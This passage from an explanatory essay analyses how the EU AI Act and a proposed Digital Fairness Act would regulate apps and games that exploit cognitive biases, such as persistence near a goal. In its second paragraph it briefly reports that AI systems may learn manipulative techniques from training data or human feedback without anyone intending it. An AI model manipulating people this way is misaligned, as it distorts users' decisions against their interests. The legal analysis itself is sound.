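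These thresholds leave out much of what a model of biases makes possible. Nearly everyone becomes more stubborn close to a goal, so this stubbornness isn't a vulnerability in the Act's sense unless a game targets a protected group such as children. For an adult player, only the ban on manipulative techniques could apply, and losing a few euros and an hour's sleep is unlikely to count as significant harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that such harms add up: one evening of scrolling keeps a person from doing her laundry, but years of it are a serious loss. Under the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time, but a regulator would still have to show that a particular system caused it.

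The word "purposefully" is also open to interpretation. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, writing before the Act was final, took it to refer to intent, which would exclude systems that manipulate only by accident. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, however, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if nobody intended it to. The guidelines exempt lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's freedom to decide. This distinction relies on much the same tests of disclosure and consent that separate the study app from the game.

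Consumer law may soon go further. The Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and as of December the European Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would forbid any trader to run an online interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. That wording doesn't require significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

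The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act changes two definitions that matter for systems that exploit biases. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a consumer decision, so a trader could break the rules by keeping people on an app as well as by selling them something. The proposal also recognises that people can be vulnerable because of personal circumstances, not just because they belong to a group. However, the circumstance has to be grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement, and an ordinary bias probably isn't. The Commission had considered a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the article on such advertising restricts only the targeting of minors and the use of sensitive data.

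The proposal directly addresses the game that sells one more level. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban pay-to-progress features for minors and let adults turn off designs that encourage compulsive spending, such as persistent prompts. An adult player would have to find that setting before midnight, while she can still think about going to bed.
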